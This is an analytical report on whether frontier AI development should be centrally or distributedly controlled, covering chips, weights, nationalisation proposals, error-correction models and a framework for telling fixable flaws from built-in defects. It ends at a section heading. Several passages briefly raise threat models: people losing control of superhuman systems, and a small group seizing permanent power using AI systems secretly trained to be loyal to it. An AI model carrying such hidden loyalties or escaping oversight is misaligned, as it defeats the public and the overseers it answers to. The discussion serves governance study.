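# Centralised and distributed control of frontier AI development, and whether the failures of central control can be fixed

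## Who controls frontier AI development and what centralising it would mean

Frontier AI development is the training and improvement of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In 2026 a small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, do this work. Control is distributed, because each company decides for itself what to train and when to release it. Under centralised control, one body would decide which frontier systems anyone trains, releases and uses, and no independent rival would have similar capability. Some politicians, company heads and commentators want to move towards centralised control for the sake of safety, democratic authority or a lead over China. Critics expect a single controller to make mistakes that nobody corrects, abuse its power and silence people who warn it.

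A developer makes a frontier model by running a training program on specialised chips for weeks or months. The program feeds the model a vast amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. Further training then rewards helpful answers and correct solutions to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. The result is a file of weights that is very expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

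### Five points of control

Control over frontier AI development can mean control over the chips, the weights, the decision to train a model, the decision to release it, or how people use it. A government or company may control one of these and have little say over the rest.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) states that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. A government can ban their export, and a cloud company can refuse to rent them out. This control over who can train frontier models weakens as training methods improve. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached almost exactly the same score in April 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025, with about a seventh of the computation, though Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

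The weights matter because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run. These are called open weights, and no one can recall them once they are published. Barnett and Scher also worry about the theft of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques that a rival could use to train an equally good model of its own.

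Developers decide internally whether to train a new system, often before outsiders know it exists. That decision matters most to people who fear that a system could escape its developer's control before anyone sells it. The developer later decides whether and how to release the system. It can publish the weights, sell access over the internet, restrict the model to chosen customers, or withhold it and still use it internally.

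The last stage is use, where developers write terms of service, customers follow or break them, and governments make laws for both. The US company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over use in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

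| Point of control | Who holds it in 2026 | Concentrated or spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | A few chip designers and manufacturers, the owners of the largest data centres, and governments that restrict exports | Concentrated |
| Model weights | For the best models, the company that trained each one; for models some months behind, anyone who downloads them | Concentrated at the top, spread out below it |
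| Decision to train | Each developer for itself | Spread over a handful of rivals |
| Decision to release | Each developer for itself | Spread over a handful of rivals |
| Use of the model | Developers through their terms, governments through law, and a very large number of users | Spread out |

### From one controller to many

The most concentrated arrangement would be an international monopoly, in which a body set up by treaty did all frontier development and member states stopped anyone else from doing it. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, favour a related arrangement in which states build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier development everywhere on demand. That would centralise the decision to train without creating a central developer.

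A national project is a kind of single project in which one organisation does all frontier development in a country, while foreign rivals continue their own. An American project would therefore centralise control within the United States but not worldwide, unless it won the contest with its rivals. In the scenario that Barnett and Scher call the US National Project, the government races ahead and then uses its lead to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide.

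One company could also come to dominate without any government decision, and some people expect the market to produce this outcome because each generation of models costs more to train. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that rising costs point to fewer developers, but not to only one. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive work) earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also pushes against monopoly. They worry more about a leader whose AI systems automate AI research and so improve themselves faster than any rival can match. For that case they suggest, among other remedies, that governments make the leader sell its rivals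 the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. That might work, but only if governments act before the leader becomes too powerful for them to control.

In a less centralised arrangement, a state could license a few companies and forbid everyone else to train frontier models. The companies would still compete and be run separately, but one authority could veto training. In the most distributed arrangement, many developers publish their weights, and nobody controls release or use.

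Governments seldom move from one of these arrangements to another in a single step. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation starts with equity stakes, subsidies, allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. He cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, and that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has received public support. These steps differ greatly in what they centralise. A veto over releases gives a government full control of one of the five points of control, while a small non-voting stake gives it control of none.

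### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one score. In the week of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 161.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark with 154.6. The uncertainty around the top two scores is several points each way, which is too much to rank those two models. Frontier scores have been rising by about 15 points a year, so Google's six-point deficit equals roughly five months of progress.

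OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. Since then, the median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the turnover between companies, because Epoch AI counts models and a company often overtakes itself. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October. Epoch also counts a change of leader however small the increase in score. Even so, no company since early 2024 has gone long without a rival of similar capability, at least among the models in the index, which leaves out systems that developers keep to themselves.

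Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the open model trailed by an average of only four months, or 8 points. Its study of 2023 to 2025 had found a lag of three months. The four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts the open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag was six months, which is more consistent with the time the frontier currently takes to advance 8 points. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their makers could not prepare for, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best work.

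Chinese companies make the strongest open models in Epoch's figures, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 first and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 second. Even if an American national project absorbed every developer in the country, people everywhere could still download models about half a year behind it.

### Proposals to centralise, and the opposition

The best-known official proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States reaches AGI first. Axios (2025) noted that Congress and the administration had little appetite for regulating AI. The proposal includes long-term contracting authority and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so it could leave several competing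 developers in place and give them a government customer with more to spend, even though the name, taken from the wartime atomic bomb programme, suggests a single state laboratory.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, raised the prospect of a government takeover of the leading developers in a 2024 essay. Barnett and Scher based their US National Project scenario on his account and on remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They say such a project would make it possible to put safeguards in place centrally and would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. They nevertheless reject it, rating the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian order as high. They consider the gravest danger to be that people lose control of AI, and they rate this risk as high both for a national project and for today's lightly regulated companies,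 because they think nobody yet knows how to steer superhuman systems. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a more hesitant case. While answering questions online on 28 February 2026, he said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), an account of the same session, describes the belief that an elected government should outrank unelected companies as core to his worldview. Fox Business reported that he also said nationalisation did not look very likely as things stood, and called for close partnership between governments and developers.

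A blunter demand came on 30 October, when the journalist Ackerman (2026) published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks its current owners are unfit to control it. He cites researchers at the companies who put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent but keep working. He also cites a draft bill backed by Anthropic which, as he reads it, would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. He adds that the public cannot see inside the laboratories and cannot tell whether the extinction forecasts are sincere or marketing. These are arguments against leaving the companies alone, but they support strict outside regulation as much as state ownership, and state ownership would not by itself let the public see inside the laboratories.

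Adam Thierer opposes public ownership in any form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he groups outright ownership ("hard" nationalisation) with equity stakes and profit-sharing deals ("soft" nationalisation). His objection also covers Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each large AI company. He argues mainly that competition reveals what no planner knows in advance, such as which technical approach works and which products people want, and that officials who part-own the industry would end up choosing the firms and the methods. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Kalash accepts a public stake if it is passive, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has reasons not to investigate its own company.

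### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western AGI project with several in a note that they updated in March 2025 and call rough. They assume that China has its own effort in either case. The number of Western projects affects how hard developers race, how concentrated power becomes, and how well the weights are secured against theft.

A merger would end the race between Western companies and so remove much of the race pressure, the incentive to be less cautious because a rival may get there first. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain could be modest, because regulation could also restrain competing companies, and competitors do some good when they scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling all Western chips should lengthen the American lead, and a long lead gives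 a developer time to slow down when its systems become dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, bureaucracy might cancel out the gain, and it would be politically hard for a project founded to beat China to pause.

Forethought is less torn about the effects on power. A single project would command more resources than any company does now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing in it. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, it would leave the rest of the world with weaker ones. It would also grow close to the government, which would remove an independent centre of power. At the extreme, Forethought warns that a small group could seize permanent control, perhaps with AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to it. Rules could limit these risks, but they would be easier to reverse than pressure from real competitors.

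A merged project would have fewer places to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a far more tempting target and might draw serious attacks earlier. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would probably do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have a stronger motive. They also see no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several companies.

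They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that centralising would do net harm because it would concentrate power. They reason from mechanisms and have not modelled the trade-off. Their guess also relies on putting the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which many in the field would dispute. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and that a single project would lower it, could accept the rest of their reasoning and still favour merging. How much a merger would concentrate power depends on how concentrated it already is. In the 2026 figures, four American companies are within about seven points of each other on Epoch's index, so a merger would now remove several real competitors.

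Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between the two. A central project might be an unaccountable monopoly or a carefully limited public body, and they would rather see people work on the design than push for or against the merger. But they had seen no convincing plan to stop such a project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. So the case for central control depends heavily on whether a good version is achievable and would stay good. Which of the failures critics predict could be fixed by better practice, and which would persist or return however carefully the project was set up?

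## Implementation flaws and built-in defects, and how to tell them apart

A failure of centralised control is an implementation flaw if people could remove it, and keep it removed, by running the project better. It is a built-in defect if it would remain likely however well they ran the project, or if central control would itself gradually undo the improvements. The remedy for an implementation flaw is better rules and managers, while a built-in defect is a reason to choose another arrangement if that arrangement would do better.

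The US government once fixed an implementation flaw in how it passed on warnings. Urgent intelligence used to take nine and a half hours to reach the White House. In 1959 the government set up CRITIC, a system that gives such messages priority over all others, and within a year the delay was under an hour. The chain of command stayed in place, so it had not made the delay unavoidable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar channel for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. But CRITIC relied on officials wanting to pass on bad news, so it could not help when someone wanted to hold it back.

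### Exact definitions

Let r(A, q) be the yearly probability of a particular failure, where A is the arrangement and q is the quality of practice, including rules, staffing, audits, security and reporting lines. Hastings-Woodhouse describes what high q might look like in a US government project. Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals and whenever computation grew by a set factor, and they could dissent anonymously through a representative. Development would stop at agreed danger thresholds. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of a new model. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, but warns that a careless project could do more damage than the present arrangement.

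With C for centralised control, the definitions are:

- A failure is an implementation flaw if some feasible q makes r(C, q) acceptably low and people can sustain that q.
- It is a built-in defect with a high floor if r(C, q) stays unacceptable at every feasible q.
- It is a built-in defect through erosion if a feasible q would make r(C, q) acceptable, but C itself lowers q over time.

The acceptable level of risk is partly a value judgement. Many people would tolerate a 10 percent yearly chance that a project misses a deadline, but hardly anyone would tolerate the same chance of a permanent seizure of power. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether a failure is built in, because one demands a lower risk. The term "feasible" also needs a limit. If it covers every imaginable practice, no failure would count as built in, because we can always imagine officials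 who never err. A reasonable limit is to call a practice feasible only if a comparable organisation has kept it up, or if someone can say who would enforce it and why they would continue to do so.

*AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests how erosion could work. People behave decently in part because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. The leaders of a project with overwhelming power would no longer need anyone else's cooperation, so they would have less reason to behave decently. Such power would also attract people who want it and who would try to take charge. Practice would get worse even though nobody had decided to lower the standard. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and its account is a hypothesis that still needs testing. The author reached it by reasoning and by questioning language models about prominent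 theories.

The same essay describes a harm that better practice could not fully remove. Even if a monopolist were benevolent, everyone else would depend on its goodwill, much as a slave depends on a kind master. The essay links this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as nondomination, under which you are free only if nobody holds arbitrary power over you, even power they never use. On that view, the harm is inherent in central control, and r(C, q) is close to 1 at any q. How much this harm matters is a moral question that evidence about accidents and abuses cannot settle.

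Some failures of central control would also occur under distributed control. If a failure had a yearly risk of 6 percent with a single controller and 5 percent with several, only the extra percentage point would count against centralising. Technical difficulty may be the largest shared cause. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that developing safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible. If it is close to impossible, a single project and five competing companies would all fail unless they stopped building. Government competence is another shared cause. Forethought points out that a good single project and good regulation of several projects both depend heavily on the US government doing its job well. Doubts about officials' ability to run a project should therefore extend to their ability to regulate companies.

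### Remedies that divide control

Some proposals to repair central control make it less central. In one of Forethought's designs, a central project would do only the initial training and the safety testing. It would have to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The project would still decide what to train, but the companies would decide what to offer customers. If this stopped the project from hoarding its best systems, the improvement would come from dividing control, and the critic would have been right about access, though the defender might still be right about training. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* considers a similar licensing scheme and raises the concern that whoever keeps the licensed companies on an equal footing would still be a single point of control.

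Auditors who report to the head of a project improve its practices without dividing control, since the head can ignore them. A board that can block a training run against the head's wishes is an outside check, because the head no longer has sole control over the decision to train. Defenders of central control who rely on such a board concede that undivided command is dangerous, though not that the world needs rival developers. Supporters of distributed control may also have to make a concession. Forethought suggests that competing companies should need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI, so that they don't neglect safety. If having several developers is safe only under that condition, the decision to train should be centralised, as defenders of central control argue.

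### Why it matters how long good practice lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a central project with poor practice has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and that good practice cuts this to 2 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent with good practice (1 − 0.98^10) and about 65 percent with poor practice (1 − 0.9^10). If good practice lapses after three years, the chance is about 55 percent (1 − 0.98^3 × 0.9^7).

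Suppose the best feasible practice at a different project never gets the yearly risk below 8 percent. Its ten-year risk is about 57 percent, almost the same as for the project whose excellent practice lasted three years, which is why erosion counts as a built-in defect. An inspector who visited the eroding project in its second year would have found a risk of 2 percent and might have declared the problem solved.

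Whether central control is safer than distributed control also depends on how long good practice lasts. Suppose several regulated rivals together produce a steady risk of 4 percent a year, or about 34 percent over ten years. The central project is then safer if its good practice lasts eight years (31 percent) and more dangerous if it lasts seven (37 percent). Knowing only that good practice is possible, or only that it tends to decay, is therefore not enough to tell which arrangement is safer. The calculation treats each year as independent and assumes that practice collapses all at once. A gradual decline would give a total between the extremes.

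### Precedents in programme evaluation and economics

Evaluators of social programmes have long distinguished bad ideas from bad execution. *Essence of Program Theory* uses the example of a policy based on apples. If the policy seems not to work, apples may do no good, but it may also be that people never ate them, or that the apples were too small or unripe. It is an implementation failure if staff did not carry out the policy correctly, and a theory failure if they did and it still did not work. Carol Weiss credits this distinction to Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research* in a 1997 chapter, which Rogers (2007) reassessed in *Theory-Based Evaluation*.

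Implementation flaws and built-in defects are harder to tell apart than they seem. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, describe Suchman's model, in which an activity should start a causal process that produces the desired effect. The programme has failed if the activity does not start the process, and the theory has failed if the process occurs without the effect. But they warn against blaming the programme without looking further when the process does not start, because the activity may rest on a mistaken theory.

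One of their cases concerns central coordination. In a metropolitan county in Florida, 33 organisations helped to develop a programme to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals. Two years later, interviewers compared these patients with patients in a similar county that had no coordinator. In the coordinated county, 72 percent had received community services, compared with 92 percent in the other county. Within a month, 36 percent had made contact with a service, compared with 81 percent. In the coordinated county, 47 percent had returned to hospital, compared with 38.5 percent in the other.

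Agencies in the coordinated county also started fewer contacts with patients. A defender of coordination could say that poor execution kept the idea from being fairly tested. But if the agencies held back because they expected the coordinator to act, coordination itself caused the poor execution, which would be a small case of erosion. The study does not establish why they held back, and the counties may have differed in ways that nobody measured. A record of who contacted whom, and why the others did not, would help to tell these explanations apart.

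In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) criticised what he called the nirvana approach, which means calling a real institution inefficient because it falls short of an ideal. He recommended comparing real institutions with one another. An ideal can still serve as a yardstick if one measures every available alternative against it. Demsetz was criticising fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had shown how free markets might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz granted that ideal government intervention might help, but objected that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

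The warning applies to both sides of the AI debate. Defenders of central control may compare today's hurried companies with a central project run by patient and honest experts, while critics may compare a corrupt central project with rivals who always expose one another's mistakes. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints Demsetz's names for three fallacies that this thinking invites: the grass is greener, the free lunch, and people could be different. A plan for a central AI project would commit the "people could be different" fallacy if it relied on officials being less ambitious than the executives they replaced. It would commit the free lunch fallacy if it made no allowance for the time its audits and boards would take in a race with China.

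Demsetz did not show that every reform fails, and choosing which alternatives to compare matters as much as comparing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could end up doing most of the largest training runs. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and would be more bureaucratic than the market. It proposes weighing these costs against gains in safety and legitimacy, and comparing the partnership with a single corporate or national project. Keeping the four projects is also a real alternative and belongs in the comparison.

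### How each side can make its claim untestable

A defender of central control can answer every failure with "it was never done properly". This claim is untestable if the failure itself is the only evidence of poor practice, because r(C, q) then looks low at high q whatever happens. To judge q independently, the defender should say which practices count as good before anyone knows how a project turned out. Examples are a board with legal power to stop training and auditors whom the project's head cannot dismiss. If a project with all the named practices fails, the defender has to count it as a failure at high q.

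Critics can be just as evasive if they treat every failure of central control as proof of a built-in defect and dismiss every success as luck. Secrecy makes this easier, because a critic can take the absence of reported abuse as a sign that reports were suppressed. Predictions that oversight will erode can also go unrefuted indefinitely, because a critic can always say the decline is still to come. A critic who expects a board to lose its independence should say roughly when, and what would show that the board had remained independent.

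In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer observes that major technological revolutions eventually bring calls for political control and that "the argument is always the same". He may be right about how often people make the argument, but to learn how often it was mistaken, a researcher would have to list the technologies that governments did centralise, including the successes, and compare them with similar ones that governments left to competing firms.

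### Six tests

No single observation separates built-in defects from implementation flaws, but these six questions help.

| Test | Result that favours the critic of central control | Result that favours the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence: does the failure come back after reform? | It comes back although people carried out the reform in full | It stays away for many years |
| Management: does it occur under good as well as poor management? | Well-run and badly run projects both suffer it | Only badly run projects suffer it |
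| Degree: does it grow with concentration? | It becomes likelier or worse as fewer bodies hold control | It is about as common whether one body or several hold control |
| Division: does it disappear when several bodies share control? | It disappears while staff and rules stay much the same | It persists |
| Mechanism: can investigators trace it to the concentration? | Evidence supports each step from concentration to failure | The chain has a gap, or starts with something a better manager could change |
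| Cost: do safeguards hold when they cost the controller something? | The controller evades or removes them | The controller obeys at real expense |

The recurrence test works only if people carried out the reform and enough time has passed to see its effects. Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, describes a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policymakers hailed as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs. By five years, some of that difference had faded. Rare failures take even longer to judge. At the yearly risks in the invented example, a project has a 90 percent chance of going five years without failure under good practice and a 59 percent chance under poor practice, so five years without failure is only about one and a half times as likely if the reform worked. Failures can also seem to recur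 because staff who feel safer reporting problems will report more of them.

The management test requires central projects that differ in how well they were managed. Rogers recommends using differences in how well people carry out a programme to test the theory behind it. Investigators have to judge the quality of management before they know the outcome, because they can find signs of poor management behind almost any disaster. A subtler error, which favours defenders of central control, is to blame managers for failures that central control caused. Perhaps only badly managed central projects fail, but most become badly managed after some years because no outsider can remove their leaders. Poor management would then be one of the steps by which central control leads to failure.

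The effect of the degree of concentration on failures is difficult to study because highly concentrated programmes tend to be secret, urgent and run by governments, and any of those conditions could cause the failures. Risk also may not rise steadily with concentration. Going from four developers to two might change little if the remaining two watch each other closely, while going from two to one removes the last competitor. Concentration also leaves fewer skilled outsiders to expose wrongdoing, so the number of known failures could fall while the true number rose.

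Dividing control is the closest thing to an experiment, but it usually comes with new leaders, new laws and more publicity, any of which may explain an improvement. Sometimes the division is only nominal. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* raises the possibility that a few projects would collude and so act like one. Developers that rely on the same data centres or the same safety method may also fail together (a common-mode failure). If the failure persists after such a division, central control may still have been the cause. A real division may remove one failure and add another, for instance if the new rivals start to race, so the final comparison has to be between total risks.

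Tracing the mechanism means breaking a claim into steps and checking each one. Weiss recommends this for social programmes, arguing that "all policy is theory" because a policy predicts that if we do A, B will follow. A critic might claim that central control leads to disaster because a manager fails to pass on an engineer's warning and nobody outside the project knows enough to object. Since this may happen in any large organisation, the critic has to show that, with several developers, a skilled outsider would have learned of the danger and acted on it. Accidents in earlier state programmes are documented in enough detail to check such steps. However, people can construct a plausible chain of causes for almost any outcome once they know it. Rogers quotes one critic, Stufflebeam, who thought it was usually not feasible to do this kind of evaluation properly.

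A safeguard that has never constrained the controller provides little evidence of whether the controller would respect it. Better evidence comes from cases where complying meant delay, lost money or lost power. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* (December 2026), OpenAI has announced that it is allowing some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess its systems from within the company. Their presence is a mildly good sign. A much better sign would be OpenAI holding back a profitable model because they objected. Even then, a controller may comply only while courts, voters or rivals can still punish it, so early compliance is weak evidence of how a project will behave once it becomes far more powerful. The removal of a safeguard can also mislead, because a controller might drop one that did not work.

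The recurrence and management tests cannot distinguish a built-in defect from a shared-cause failure. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of AI system safe, accidents will recur after every reform and under excellent managers, whether there is one developer or ten. Only evidence about the degree of concentration, the effects of dividing control, or the mechanism behind the failures can show that concentration is responsible.

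### How much one observation should change a belief

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds that a failure is built in equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the new evidence if the failure is built in, divided by its probability if it is not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer considers a built-in defect and an implementation flaw equally likely before a well-executed reform. The observer gives the failure a 60 percent chance of recurring after the reform if it is built in and a 20 percent chance if it was a flaw. If it recurs, the odds of a built-in defect rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent.

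The result depends on the starting probability. An observer who began with a 20 percent probability of a built-in defect would end at 43 percent after the failure recurred. If it did not recur, an observer who began with even odds should lower the probability to 33 percent, because non-recurrence has a 40 percent chance under a built-in defect and an 80 percent chance under an implementation flaw. Starting from even odds, a second recurrence would raise the odds of a built-in defect to 9:1 only if it were independent of the first. If the same officials repeat the same mistake, the second recurrence adds much less evidence.

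These figures leave out shared causes. Suppose the observer starts with three equally likely explanations and thinks that a shared-cause failure would also recur 60 percent of the time. After a recurrence, the probability is 43 percent for a built-in defect, 43 percent for a shared cause and 14 percent for an implementation flaw. The recurrence is strong evidence that better practice was not enough, but it doesn't show whether dividing control would help.

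One failure under poor management is weak evidence of a built-in defect because both sides expected it. If a badly run project had a 90 percent chance of failing given a built-in defect and an 80 percent chance given an implementation flaw, its failure would raise an observer's confidence in a built-in defect from 50 to only 53 percent. A failure in a well-run project is stronger evidence. If the corresponding chances were 50 and 10 percent, the same observer's confidence would rise from 50 to 83 percent. One failure in a project that defenders had praised beforehand therefore supports a critic's case more than several failures in projects that everyone expected to go wrong.

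### From competing companies to a monopoly

Much of the evidence about frontier developers comes from companies that compete with one another. If one of them releases a dangerous model too early, the cause may be race pressure, which a worldwide monopoly would not face from outside, or an overconfident chief executive, whom a monopoly could also have. Such an incident is about as likely whether or not a monopoly would have built-in defects, so it is little evidence either way.

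*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes some of the current risk to competition among several companies. It suggests that a unified global project could better balance development and safety research, but acknowledges that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states and could become powerful relative to any one of them. The project would therefore remove a known cause of failure but create the conditions for another, which cannot be studied in the record of competing companies. Ackerman relies largely on that record when he calls for nationalisation, so he would also need evidence about how a state-owned developer would behave.

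Good conduct by competing companies is no easier to extrapolate to a single project. The same December newsletter reports that Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing the frontier and described steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Those steps may come from conviction, but they may also help Anthropic look more responsible than its rivals, as Forethought suggests of published safety research. A monopolist would have no rivals, so it would lack that incentive. A defender of central control who cites Anthropic's restraint as a sign of how a single project would behave makes the same mistake as a critic who cites a rushed release.

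Company failures are weaker evidence about some kinds of monopoly than others. A single American project would still compete with China, and Forethought notes that teams inside one project might race each other. Failures caused by haste are therefore better evidence about a national project than about an international one without competitors. Some company failures have little to do with rivals, for example when employees hide an error to protect their careers. These failures better predict how a monopoly would behave, especially if they occur in decisions where the company had nothing to gain by being first.

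## Mistakes by a single decision-maker and the value of independent checks

The critics' argument that nobody would correct a single controller's mistakes has three premises:

- Every decision-maker sometimes judges a dangerous system to be safe.
- Rival developers catch such mistakes or limit the damage.
- A single controller has no rivals.

All decision-makers make mistakes, so the argument against a single controller depends on whether rivals would help to catch or limit them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of having many developers, calls a lone developer a single point of failure. It also argues that one organisation usually spends less on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) than many organisations combined. According to the essay, the public has often found problems in new AI models that extensive testing by developers and their contractors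 had missed.

If one developer wrongly holds back a good system, a rival can release a similar one. A rival can also expose a flaw in a competitor's product or sell customers something safer, but it usually can't stop a competitor from releasing a dangerous system. Exposing the flaw afterwards may be enough if people can repair the damage, but it is too late if the developer has published the weights or if the first misuse kills a great many people.

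### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) worked out how the organisation of fallible reviewers affects their combined mistakes, comparing hierarchies with what they called polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a lower office examines each project and passes those it likes to a higher office, so a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so it goes ahead if either approves.

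In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let p be the probability that a reviewer approves a given project. A hierarchy then accepts the project with probability p², and a polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p. The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is never negative. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, under any definition of good and bad.

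Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous AI systems and wrongly blocks 10 percent of beneficial ones.

| Arrangement | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of withholding a beneficial system |
|---|---|---|
| One controller with one reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent developers, any of which may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One controller with two independent reviewers, each with a veto | 1% | 19% |
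| One controller with two reviewers who always err together | 10% | 10% |
| One controller with three independent reviewers, deciding by majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Five independent developers, each with two independent reviewers who have a veto | 4.9% | 0.02% |

With five developers, the dangerous system stays off the market only if all five judge it correctly, which happens 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). With two vetoes, the controller releases it only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The vetoes also make the controller more likely to reject a good system, because either reviewer can block it by mistake. This happens 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²). The majority vote reduces both errors, but the controller has to pay for a third review. It is a simple case of the committees that Sah and Stiglitz later added to their comparison in *Committees,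 Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

Critics and defenders of central control can each find support in this table by choosing convenient rows. A defender who sets the well-reviewed central project (1 percent) against five careless developers (41 percent) is comparing good practice with bad. When every developer has the same two reviewers, the central project is still about five times safer on dangerous releases (1 percent against 4.9 percent). However, five well-run developers are safer than a central project with only one reviewer.

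Which error matters more depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. If 1 system in 100 is dangerous, the five developers with single reviewers release 0.41 dangerous systems per hundred on average and withhold almost nothing. The controller with two vetoes releases 0.01 dangerous systems per hundred and withholds about 19 beneficial ones. The vetoes are then worthwhile if releasing a dangerous system does at least 47 times as much harm as withholding a beneficial one. If 10 systems in 100 are dangerous, the vetoes are worthwhile at a little over 4 times as much harm. People who think a dangerous release could kill millions will accept the withholding of many beneficial systems, but people who expect ordinary, repairable accidents may not.

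The 41 percent figure is based on the assumption that developers are no more careful when others can also release. Sah and Stiglitz found that they should be more careful. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its approval and that another firm may already have rejected the same project, so it sets a stricter standard than an office in a hierarchy would. With standards adjusted this way, a polyarchy does not necessarily accept more bad projects than a hierarchy. In one worked example, the polyarchy made more profit whenever fewer than half of the projects were good.

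Five AI developers could match the single reviewer's 10 percent if each reduced its error rate to about 2 percent. But firms in the model bear the losses from their own bad projects, while an AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Race pressure also gives it a reason to relax its standard. The extra caution in the model is therefore a weak reason to trust competing AI companies.

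In the model, several developers can also avoid the 41 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system if each can veto the others' releases. A polyarchy in which any unit may veto a project gives the same results as a hierarchy in which all must approve. With five developers, a dangerous system would get through only if all five were wrong, but they would wrongly block a beneficial system 41 percent of the time. Each would also have to tell the others what it had rejected, and Sah and Stiglitz count this coordination as a drawback of veto arrangements.

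### The unilateralist's curse

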